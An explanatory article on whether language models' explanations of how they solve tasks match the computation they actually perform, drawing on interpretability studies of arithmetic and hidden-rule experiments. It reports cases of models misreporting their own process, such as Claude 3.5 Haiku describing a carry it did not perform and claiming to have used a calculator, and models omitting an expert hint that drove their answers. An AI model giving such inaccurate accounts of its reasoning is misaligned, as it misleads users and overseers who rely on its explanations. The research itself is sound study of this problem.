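# Consistency between solving a task and explaining how it should be solved in language models

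## What has to agree with what

A large language model can both solve a problem and describe how to solve it. Solve-explain consistency is the agreement between how a model solves a task and what it says about how the task is or should be solved. People rely on this agreement whenever they read a model's explanation to decide whether to trust its answer.

The sum 27 + 48 has an answer, 75, and a textbook procedure, meaning a method that gives the right answer if carried out correctly. Here the procedure is to add 7 and 8 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, then add 2, 4 and the carried 1 to get 7. When a model does the sum, the mechanism is the computation inside the model that produces "75". The stated procedure is what the model writes if someone asks how it got the answer.

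The mechanism a model uses can look nothing like the textbook procedure. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) analyzed three mid-sized models and found that all three represent a number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line that tracks the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 27 and 48 on the circle that repeats every 10, 27 is seven tenths of the way round and 48 is eight tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which lands on 5, the last digit of the answer. On the circle that repeats every 100, the same addition lands on 75. No step in this account corresponds to carrying a 1. The method still works fairly well. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, the weakest model scored 77.2% and the strongest, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 98.0%.

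A model that adds without carrying could still write "I carried the 1", because its training text is full of people explaining addition that way. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, did this after adding 36 and 59 by a different method.

### Two ways to explain wrongly

"Explaining wrongly" can mean being wrong about the task or being wrong about the model. A stated procedure is wrong about the task if following it gives a wrong answer. For example, "Add the tens, add the ones, and write the results side by side" turns 27 + 48 into 615. A stated procedure is wrong about the model if it would work but the model did something else, as in the story about carrying. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly describes the mechanism behind the answer.

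An explanation can also be faithful and wrong about the task. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models predict carries by looking only one column to the right. In 147 + 255, the tens column adds up to 9, so this rule predicts no carry into the hundreds, and the first digit comes out as 3. But the ones column adds up to 12, which pushes the tens to 10, and the right answer is 402. If a model described its one-column rule accurately, the explanation would be faithful, but a reader who followed it would get some sums wrong. A pupil should prefer the textbook procedure, while someone trying to work out when the model will fail needs the faithful explanation.

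A model may solve a task but be unable to say how, like Claude 3.5 Haiku with its sum, or it may explain a task but be unable to do it. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) gives a well-known example of the second mismatch from that year's models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o correctly described how to compare two decimals, then called 9.11 larger than 9.9. The table compares these two mismatches with cases where a model can both solve and explain a task, or can do neither. Its other two examples come from Lindsey and colleagues.

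| | Method described correctly | Method described wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Task solved** | Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the square root of 0.64 by way of the square root of 64, as its written working indicates | Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, then describes a carry it did not perform |
| **Task not solved** | Claude Sonnet 4 explains how to compare decimals, then gets 9.9 and 9.11 the wrong way round | Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently guesses the cosine of 23423 and writes that it used a calculator |

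In the top row, "correctly" means that the explanation is right about the model. It can only mean right about the task in the bottom row, because a model that had followed the decimal procedure would have got the right answer.

Linguists and psychologists have long described such gaps by distinguishing competence from performance. Competence is the underlying capacity, or in the philosopher and psychologist Chaz Firestone's words "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity", and performance is what someone does on a particular occasion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) draws on that definition to argue that neither guarantees the other, since someone with a map can get lost and someone without one can find the way. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) apply the point to testing, where a model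 may have a capacity but fail because of a question's format. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) objects to extending the distinction from people to models. It argues that people fail on deeply nested sentences because they run short of working memory, whereas there is no reason to expect more time or memory to change a model's behaviour on them. This objection is stronger for a model that answers at once than for one that can write out its working first. Explaining a method is also a performance, so a correct explanation does not prove that the model can carry out the method, and a failed calculation does not prove that it lacks the method.

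### What happens inside the model

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. A layer typically has two parts. One is a set of attention heads, each of which selects earlier token positions and copies information from them. The other, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes the information at each position separately. The numbers at any point in the stack are the model's internal activations. One trip through the whole stack, called a forward pass, produces a prediction for the next token.

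A model that answers "75" straight away does the sum within a forward pass. It can also write out its working before the final answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so the model can use its written working to reach the answer. If someone asks for an explanation afterwards, the model produces it in further forward passes, when the answer has already been written.

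A circuit is a small set of connected parts that together cause a particular behaviour. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J most closely. In that model, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers being added to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then combine them into the sum, and later MLPs turn the sum into a token. Of the model's 448 attention heads, 20 accounted for about 84% of the heads' total contribution.

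The evidence for such claims comes largely from activation patching, a way to find out what a piece of the model causes. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, say 27 + 48, and saves an internal activation. Then comes a corrupted prompt, say 61 + 48, on which the model heads for 109. During that second run the researcher pastes in the saved activation and watches whether 75 comes back. van Duijn and colleagues give the usual score, where P is the probability of the clean answer in each run:

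effect = (P patched − P corrupted) / (P clean − P corrupted)

A score near 1 means that the pasted activation was enough to restore the answer, and a score near 0 means it made no difference. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead pasted in a reconstruction of the number built only from their helix, and measured how much the model's raw score for the right answer rose. The real activation raised it by 8.34 at best, the helix by 7.21, and a reconstruction from simple powers of the number by 3.09. So the helix holds most of what the model uses when it adds. On some other tasks, such as integer division, the helix did worse than a generic statistical summary of the activation, so it probably doesn't capture everything about how these models store numbers.

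Patching can also separate steps that a textbook treats as one. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes circuits for individual digit positions. One experiment started from 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activity of the tens circuit with its activity during 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens column produces a carry. The output should become 628 if the tens circuit also held the carry, or 528 if it held only the digit. The experiments suggested that the digit circuits work largely independently and that carries are handled elsewhere.

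### Three ways to test agreement

The simplest test is to have the model check its own answer. The model first acts as a generator and produces an answer, such as "75", then acts as a validator and judges in a separate prompt whether that answer is correct. Generator-validator consistency (GV-consistency) is the share of cases in which the judgement agrees with what the model produced. If they disagree, at least one of the two responses must be wrong, so the test can reveal errors without an answer key.

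Agreement is much weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake twice. Studies of a related kind of consistency, in which a model answers one question in several wordings, illustrate this. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found that 60% of wrong answers to financial questions reached a consistency of 0.80, the standard threshold for filters that keep only stable answers. Of these stable errors, 77.7% were identical under every rewording. A consistent answer also does not imply a faithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested six models on clinical questions and found that their explanations tended to be less faithful where their answers were more consistent (a rank correlation of −0.466). One interpretation is that a model that always gives the same answer may be relying on a stable shortcut. Checking an answer does not test the model's stated procedure,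 let alone the mechanism that produced the answer.

Simulatability brings the explanation in. It is the extent to which an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of, for instance, a patient who may have heart disease, and collected a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Other models then had to predict the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

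gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations from all 18 models helped predict the model's answer to the next case, reducing prediction errors by 11% to 37%. Going from 70% to 80% correct would reduce errors by one third. But 5 to 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 was given a case where a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were swapped.

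A gain does not by itself show that the explanation draws on something inside the model, because any sensible explanation might help an observer, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model family. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but only a little, since the unrelated models' explanations also produced gains of 28 to 33%.

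A convincing explanation need not be faithful, and human readers may learn less from explanations than they believe. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers. With explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

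Simulatability can fail to detect a false explanation, as addition shows. If a model always adds correctly, the explanation that it carries digits predicts every answer, even though the model computes the sum in a different way. The gain would not reveal the problem either, because an observer who can add needs no explanation to predict the answers. Simulatability is most useful where the model's behaviour is hard to guess.

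The last of the three tests, comparing the explanation with the mechanism, is the only one that addresses faithfulness directly. It is also the hardest to do, and it requires access to a model's internals, which according to van Duijn and colleagues limits most such research to small models and narrow tasks. Lindsey and colleagues, who had full access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

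Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had picked a certain wrong option. In three models this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet in three of the four models tested the explanation credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The explanations left out a cause of the answers, but the transcripts don't show whether the computation behind the explanation ignored the expert or used the remark without mentioning it.

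Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that encoded which option the expert had named, and altered the activations along it. In the most promising case this had a clear effect, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert, reproduced 61 to 76% of it. Information can be present in a model, and disturbing it can change the output, even if the model didn't use it for the purpose in question. A claim about mechanism therefore needs a control like the scrambled labels. If the control reproduces much of the effect, the experiment doesn't settle whether the model used the information that way.

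### When consistency hides the problem

Developers can train for agreement using fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rates the model's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. If the score rewards consistency, consistency will probably rise. Masking occurs when measured consistency rises but the answers don't improve, or the stated procedure is still wrong about the mechanism.

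*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) appears to contain an example. Its models judge a scenario against single rules and against the whole set of rules, and these verdicts should be logically consistent. Reinforcement learning made Qwen3-8B far less inconsistent, but it also left the model answering yes to almost every question about the whole set. Gemma 4 31B, trained with the same recipe, did not do this. Both runs would have looked successful from the consistency score alone, and the difference was visible in the number of yes and no answers.

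Training for consistency can also improve accuracy. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trained a model that looks up documents before answering, and rewarded it only for giving similar answers to reworded questions. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, was 51.5%, compared with 42.0% for an ordinary system of the same type. The proposed reason is that a correct answer is easier to reproduce across wordings than an invented one. The trained model can still give consistently wrong answers to some questions, so accuracy should be checked separately against known answers.

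Masking in explanations is harder to detect because the answers may be correct throughout. The best test inputs are those on which the stated procedure and the suspected mechanism give different results. For 147 + 255, column addition gives 402 and the one-column rule gives 302. If a model learns to recite column addition but still answers 302, training has changed its explanation but not its arithmetic. If the two methods agree on every input, as carrying and the helix would if both worked perfectly, behaviour cannot distinguish them, so researchers have to compare the mechanism before and after training.

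## Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, then says how

In a well-known comparison of a model's mechanism with its stated procedure, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a single sum, 36 + 59. They told Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer in one word, so it could not write out any working. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This correctly describes the textbook procedure. To see whether it also described what the model had done, the team traced the computation that led to 95.

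### Tracing the 95

The team's main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model produces one token of its output on a particular prompt. A diagram of individual neurons, the basic units of an MLP, would be hard to read because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to imitate the output of the model's MLPs using units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6.

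Each feature active on the prompt becomes a node in the graph, and arrows show how strongly one feature raises or lowers another's activity. An arrow's weight is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second, and the weights of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers delete those that contribute little to the output, group features that do similar jobs, and label the groups by hand.

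To label the arithmetic features, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plotted which sums activated each feature. Each axis of the plot shows one of the two numbers. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 appears as a grid of evenly spaced points.

The graph for 36 + 59 contains a rough pathway and an exact one, which run in parallel. On the rough pathway, features for the approximate size of each number feed a feature for "something near 36" plus "something near 60", which feeds a feature for sums near 92. (These labels describe ranges, so they needn't add up exactly.) The exact pathway computes only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The model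 then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in a memorized addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues show why a model needs such entries. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold, and each of the two numbers contributes to that total separately. A single feature that detected every sum equal to 5 would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four numbers, so the inputs for these two sums add up to the same amount as the inputs for the first two, and at least one of them must also pass the threshold. The feature would then also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. Detecting a sum therefore takes an intermediate step, which the memorized pairs supply.

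The graph describes an imitation of the model, so the team tested it on the model itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if the exact pathway had added 9 to 9 and the rough one had stayed the same. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have given 92, but it gave 91, so this way of predicting the digit isn't fully reliable. The tests better supported the claim that the pathways are separate. Interfering with the last-digit features left the estimate near 92 mostly unchanged, and interfering with the size features didn't affect the last-digit pathway.

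The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a text with no explicit sum. The text was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This makes it unlikely that the model had simply memorized the answer to 36 + 59.

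### Why the explanation describes another method

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two different learning processes. The model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, where people talk about carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its internal connections in whatever way made its next-token predictions more accurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, notes that this gives the model no hints about which method to use. A model could therefore get better at both adding and explaining addition without its explanation coming to match its computation.

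This account fits the model's false description, which was the one people usually give. But the team offered it as an interpretation and did not test it. One test would be to disable the rough pathway and ask the question again. If the explanation comes only from imitation, the model should still mention a carried 1.

The team also traced only the answer, not the words of the explanation. They followed the 95 back through the conversation and found the same features as on the bare prompt, which rules out the model adding differently in a chat. The model produced the explanation in later forward passes, in which its attention heads could copy information from the position where it had worked out the sum, so some record of the mechanism may have been available to the model. The false explanation shows that the model did not report the mechanism, but it does not show whether the model had access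 to it.

### How other models add

Other research groups have described arithmetic inside models quite differently, though none of their descriptions matches the textbook procedure. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found represents a number *a* by nine quantities, namely *a* itself and a cosine and a sine for each of four circles:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

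T is the number of steps round a circle, and C is a table of weights, fitted to the model, that turns the nine quantities into an activation. On the ten-step circle, each step is 36 degrees. The number 36 ends in 6, so it sits at 216 degrees, and 59 sits at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. Researchers call this method the "Clock" because it resembles moving a hand round a dial.

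Each step on the hundred-step circle is only 3.6 degrees. The number 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4, and their total of 342 is the position of 95. This circle would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but an error of 4 degrees turns 95 into 96. The same error is too small to matter on the ten-step circle. The hundred-step circle can therefore supply the sum's rough size and the ten-step circle its exact last digit, much like Claude's two pathways. Ameisen and colleagues likewise describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock. They also found some features that circles cannot describe, such as one for numbers that start with 95.

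Adding angles takes some work, because the helix stores cosines and sines and not the angles themselves. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use a standard identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 216 and 324 degrees this gives (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees. The researchers could not find this multiplication inside the model, so their evidence comes from the step's inputs and outputs. For example, when they replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with simple periodic curves, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. They also warn that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses at once. The helix for the sum mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a case that fits the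 Clock poorly. In a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic, the activations showed the last digits of the two inputs but hardly any trace of the last digit of the sum.

#### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined some of the same models neuron by neuron and concluded that they use no single algorithm. In the paper's main example, 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number or a result with a particular remainder. Each neuron raises the right answer's score only slightly, but 158 fits more of the active patterns than other numbers do, so it ends up with the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of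 simple rules that each help but don't determine the answer alone.

They found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for Llama 3 8B to do arithmetic correctly. For each of the four operations, they could match 91% of the most important neurons to a rule that a person would recognize. They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on problems to which the rule applied, and it fell less on other problems. If many rules contribute to each answer, one would expect a model that loses a whole rule to still get most answers right. Losing a step in a procedure such as column addition should do more damage.

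The model's mistakes also fit this account. Nikankin and colleagues found slightly more relevant neurons on problems the model got wrong than on those it got right, but those neurons pushed less strongly towards the right answer. They also examined saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of its training. Its arithmetic already relied on heuristics at the earliest stage where it could calculate well, so they had probably not replaced an earlier, more orderly method.

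A faithful explanation from such a model would list many partial rules and the strength of each. Hardly anyone writes about arithmetic this way, so a model that learns to explain by imitation would have almost no examples to learn from. The researchers caution that they looked for rules people can recognize, and that models that read numbers one digit at a time may work differently.

#### Circuits for single digits

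The digit circuits in *Modular Arithmetic* are more orderly than this, since changing the group of neurons for one digit can change that digit alone. For example, giving the units group the activity it had during 261 + 512 = 773 could make the model answer 347 + 231 with 573 instead of 578. In Llama 3 8B, this kind of swap produced the intended number in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were about half as high in the much larger Llama 3 70B. The digit groups therefore affect the answer but don't fully control it.

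These groups may be compatible with the bag of heuristics. In a small exploratory check, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and a neuron for even results belonged to the units group. A rule about ranges or remainders could therefore be part of a circuit for one digit.

The digit-circuit description is the closest of these to column addition, since each column has its own circuit. But the circuits work in parallel, whereas a pupil adds the columns from right to left, and some other part of the model seems to handle the carries.

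#### The same sum in words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether models use the same neurons for different phrasings of a calculation. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the neurons for each form by their effect on the answer. A small group of neurons ranked highly in all three forms. They then took calculations that a model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

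Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures arise because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the model uses a different circuit for each form. The experiment is better evidence for the shared circuit than for this explanation of the failures. The copied neurons are in the later half of the model, at the position where the answer forms, so copying them may just carry over the finished answer. But together with the journal reference example in Claude, the result suggests that models reuse the parts they use for addition in many settings. None of the three forms requires an explanation, so the study doesn't show whether explanations use the same neurons.

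Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied when and where Llama 3 8B does the calculation. They blocked the exchange of information between tokens for roughly the first half of the layers, then let the last token collect information from the others for only two layers. In the remaining layers, the last token had to finish alone. The model still correctly answered 99.5% of the three-number sums it had got right before. It evidently doesn't need to add the first two numbers at an earlier position and store the result there, as a person working from left to right might. An explanation that describes the sum as a series of such stages would be wrong about this model.

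### Small models can learn to carry

Such networks may still be able to learn to carry digits. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small models from scratch on only addition and subtraction. The models each had about 10 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), compared with 8 billion in Llama 3 8B. Twenty-nine of them made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems, with numbers of up to 15 digits.

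These models write their answers from left to right, so they have to know about carries before they write the first digit. Take 555 + 448. The hundreds add up to 9, which becomes 10 only if the tens produce a carry. The tens also add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the ones do. The ones add up to 13, so the carry passes through every column and the answer is 1003. The models sort each column into one of three classes:

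- a sum of 10 or more always produces a carry
- a sum of 8 or less never does
- a sum of 9 produces a carry only if the column to its right does

A model resolves all the uncertain columns before it writes the first digit. Quirke and colleagues checked this with activation patching and found that changing only the carry that decided a particular digit changed that digit and no other. One would not expect this result from Claude's rough and exact pathways. An earlier single-layer model had reached 99% accuracy but failed when a carry had to pass through several columns. For example, it answered 901 to 555 + 446. The researchers therefore added many such cases to the training data.

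These models have a vocabulary of 14 symbols, so they can't explain anything. If one could, "I carried the 1" would be a faithful explanation, but "I started with the ones" would not. General-purpose models probably add differently because long chains of carries are rare in ordinary text, so approximate methods are usually good enough. But training on arithmetic doesn't guarantee a general procedure. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* reports that accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers after a change that made numerical information easier to read inside the model.

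### How wrong was Claude's explanation?

The explanation has three steps, and one of them has a fairly close counterpart in the graph.

| What Claude 3.5 Haiku described | What the graph contains |
|---|---|
| Adding 6 and 9 to get 15 | A memorized pair of endings, 6 and 9, that leads to a sum ending in 5 |
| Carrying the 1 | No corresponding step |
| Adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 | An estimate near 92, which helps to fix the 9 |

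A description can leave out detail and still be fair. "I carried the 1" would be fair if the model detected that the ones column overflows and used this to raise the tens digit from 8 to 9. In the graph, however, the estimate near 92 already includes the extra ten, because it comes from the approximate sizes of 36 and 59. The interventions also suggest that the model does not carry. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the pair 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about 5, whereas losing a carry should have lowered them by 10.

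The charitable reading may fit other models better. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular quantity from a model's activations. In a chat version of Llama 3 8B, the probes could read sums, individual digits and carries, and these became readable in sequence through the layers. If that model's explanation mentioned a carry, it would at least refer to something the activations represent. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, so the explanation could still be unfaithful.

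A step missing from Claude's graph may still exist in the model. The features reproduce the output of Claude's MLPs with an error of about 22%, which the graph marks as unexplained. The graph also shows what the attention heads copy, but not why they attend to one position rather than another. Some carrying could happen in these gaps. The interventions make it unlikely that a carry is the main source of the 9, but they don't rule out a minor contribution.

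The self-report is a single exchange, and the question was ambiguous. "How did you get that?" can be a request for a report of what happened or for an explanation of the method, which is what a teacher would normally give a pupil who asked. Claude's reply was a good answer to the second request. A stronger study would use many sums and several wordings, make clear that the question is about the actual process, and compare each reply with a graph. This would take a lot of work, because Anthropic reported in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind even a short prompt. No published study appears to have done this for arithmetic. The large study by Mayne and colleagues, with 7,000 test cases, compares explanations with behaviour, not circuits.

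Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024, before the team published its findings, but a newer model may have read about the two pathways in its training data. If asked the same question, it could describe them without any knowledge of its own workings. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that it is hard to find a task that a model can do only by introspection. Researchers would need to ask about a mechanism that nobody has described, or change the mechanism and see whether the model's report changes too.

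People misreport their methods too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people gave confident but false reasons for what they had done. In one, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality, and when the researchers asked about position, nearly all denied that it had played a part. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often work out a plausible reason from common beliefs about why people act as they do, and so give much the same reasons as an outside observer would. Claude's explanation is similar, since anyone who had learned column addition at school could have given it without seeing the model.

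## Models that learn a hidden rule and are asked to state it

Researchers had to trace how Claude adds before they could judge its explanation. Another approach is to choose a rule, train a model to follow it without telling it the rule, and then ask it what the rule is. The researchers know the correct answer in advance. They know less about the mechanism, but the explanation only has to match the rule. For example, "I took the difference between the two numbers" would be correct however the model subtracts.

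### Four tasks, one forward pass

Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, took this approach with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They fine-tuned the models to answer at once, without written working, on four tasks:

- sorting four to eight different whole numbers into increasing order
- a table lookup with a hidden subtraction
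- Hot Square Capture, a small board game that the team invented
- chess puzzles, for which the model gave only the first move

The prompt for the lookup task contains one table that maps Greek letters to numbers and another that maps numbers to colours. Suppose the first table gives α = 3 and β = 11, and the second gives 3 = red, 8 = green and 11 = blue. The answer for α and β is green, because 11 − 3 = 8. The instructions don't include the subtraction step, so the model has to learn it from examples.

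Every example comes with new tables. In the next one, α may be 9, β may be 4 and 5 may be white, so memorizing that α and β go with green doesn't help. The model has to find both numbers, get their difference and look up its colour, all within the forward pass, because it writes only the colour. It might recall the difference from memorized number pairs instead of calculating it, but it needs the difference either way, since nothing else links the letters to the colour.

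In Hot Square Capture, two players each have one piece on a four-by-four board and move it one square at a time, never diagonally. A player wins by capturing the other piece, but only from a "hot" square, where the column number plus the row number is even. For example, a piece can capture from b2 (2 + 2 = 4) but not from b3 (2 + 3 = 5).

After training, the team asked the models to justify particular answers and, in a separate conversation, to explain the rules of the task (except in chess). Claude Haiku 4.5, given the rules, graded the replies. Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but the explanations did not improve in chess or Hot Square Capture, where the models made up reasons. One reply about Hot Square Capture required that "the square between the two pieces is a hot square", a condition that doesn't exist in the game. In chess, Llama gave half-readable justifications that named pieces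 only by their squares, while gpt-oss-20b became less able to write coherently about the game.

Both models could explain sorting, though not reliably. Some explanations described the list as ordered by string length and then alphabetically. The team counts this as a mistake, but if shorter strings come first, the rule puts whole numbers in the right order (7, 12, 45), so it would predict every answer the model gave. The good explanations of sorting are weak evidence too, because the model could see its own sorted list when it wrote them, and anyone who saw that list could name the rule.

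### When a correct rule is only a guess

The team concludes that models trained to answer in one pass can't give a correct reason for their answers, with sorting as a partial exception. A variant of the lookup task, in which the model had to add the two numbers, at first looked like another exception because the trained model named the addition rule a substantial fraction of the time. But the team later found that the model had guessed the rule at a similar rate before any training. Addition is an obvious guess given two letters, a table of numbers and a table of colours.

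A hypothetical model that names the right rule in 40 of 100 attempts both before and after training has not shown that it knows what it learned, because it may be guessing. The same doubt applies to sorting, since increasing order is the first rule most people would think of. A fair test needs either a rule that is hard to guess or a count of how often the model guesses the rule before training.

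The rules of Hot Square Capture are hard to guess, and before training both models replied that they didn't know them. The team also trained the models on this game by reinforcement learning, this time letting them write their reasoning before each move, and expected coherent reasoning about the rules to develop. Both models learned to play, but their reasoning was incoherent or illegible, and neither could state the rules afterwards. Llama began to give false rules, while gpt-oss-20b still wrote that it didn't know the actual rules. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where the study appeared, found this unsurprising because writing "I know the rules" would not have increased the model's reward.

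It is also possible that the models never learned the hot-square rule. The game has only 480 positions, and 86% of them are draws if both sides play well, so a model might learn a good move for each position without learning a general rule about captures. Its failure to state the rule would then be weak evidence of poor self-knowledge. The lookup task avoids this problem because the tables keep changing.

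Ryd and colleagues name narrow learning as a limitation of their study. For instance, the models that had learned to sort did notably worse at inserting a new number into a sorted list. A model with such a narrow skill may have no general method to describe. The long chess training also damaged the models' ability to explain anything. They tended to answer questions about chess with a chess move, even though the team had mixed ordinary instructions into the training data to prevent this. A model may therefore explain a chess move badly because it can no longer discuss chess.

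One commenter doubted that the results would extend beyond two small models, which the commenter thought had not been trained to reason. Ryd agreed that the team should test more models, but pointed out that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and was only half a year old. The commenter withdrew the point and found the results more surprising. Another commenter proposed rewarding a model for reasoning that leads an untrained copy to the same answer. To keep the model from cheating by writing the answer into its reasoning, it would have to write general instructions before it saw the problem. Ryd thought that such training might struggle to get started if the model couldn't already explain anything.

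### ArticulateRules

In an older paper, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) checked more thoroughly whether models were following the intended rule. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, uses 29 kinds of simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". Each input is a string of five words or digits, labelled "True" if it satisfies the rule and "False" if it doesn't. The model sees a few dozen labelled strings and has to label a new one. In other prompts it has to pick the rule from two options or state it in its own words.

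A model can label ordinary strings correctly while using a slightly different rule from the intended one. If the intended rule is "contains the word 'dog'", only a string containing "DOG" shows whether capital letters matter. The researchers therefore altered the inputs in 15 ways, such as replacing "cat" with the Spanish "gato" or splitting "frog" into "fro g". If a model still labels these strings correctly, the intended rule is at least a close description of its behaviour.

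The table gives each model's average scores on the three kinds of rule it applied best. Curie is a smaller model in the GPT-3 family. Guessing would score about 50% in every column except the last, where it would score about zero.

| Model | Labels ordinary strings | Labels altered strings | Picks the rule from two | States the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie | 93.8% | 76.1% | 43.8% | 1.0% |
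| GPT-3 | 99.0% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 71.9% |

GPT-3 applied its best rules almost as well as GPT-4 did, but stated them only about a tenth as often. Being able to apply a rule therefore doesn't guarantee being able to state it. GPT-4 was also trained to follow instructions, which may explain some of the difference.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning GPT-3. They first trained it to label strings, including altered ones, until it scored above 90% on ten kinds of rule, but it still could not state any of them. Next they trained it on correct explanations of nine kinds of rule and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. It never correctly stated seven of the ten, and it scored above 15% on only one, even though the prompt still contained 32 labelled strings. By the researchers' own check, 16 were enough for a person to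 work out even the hardest rule.

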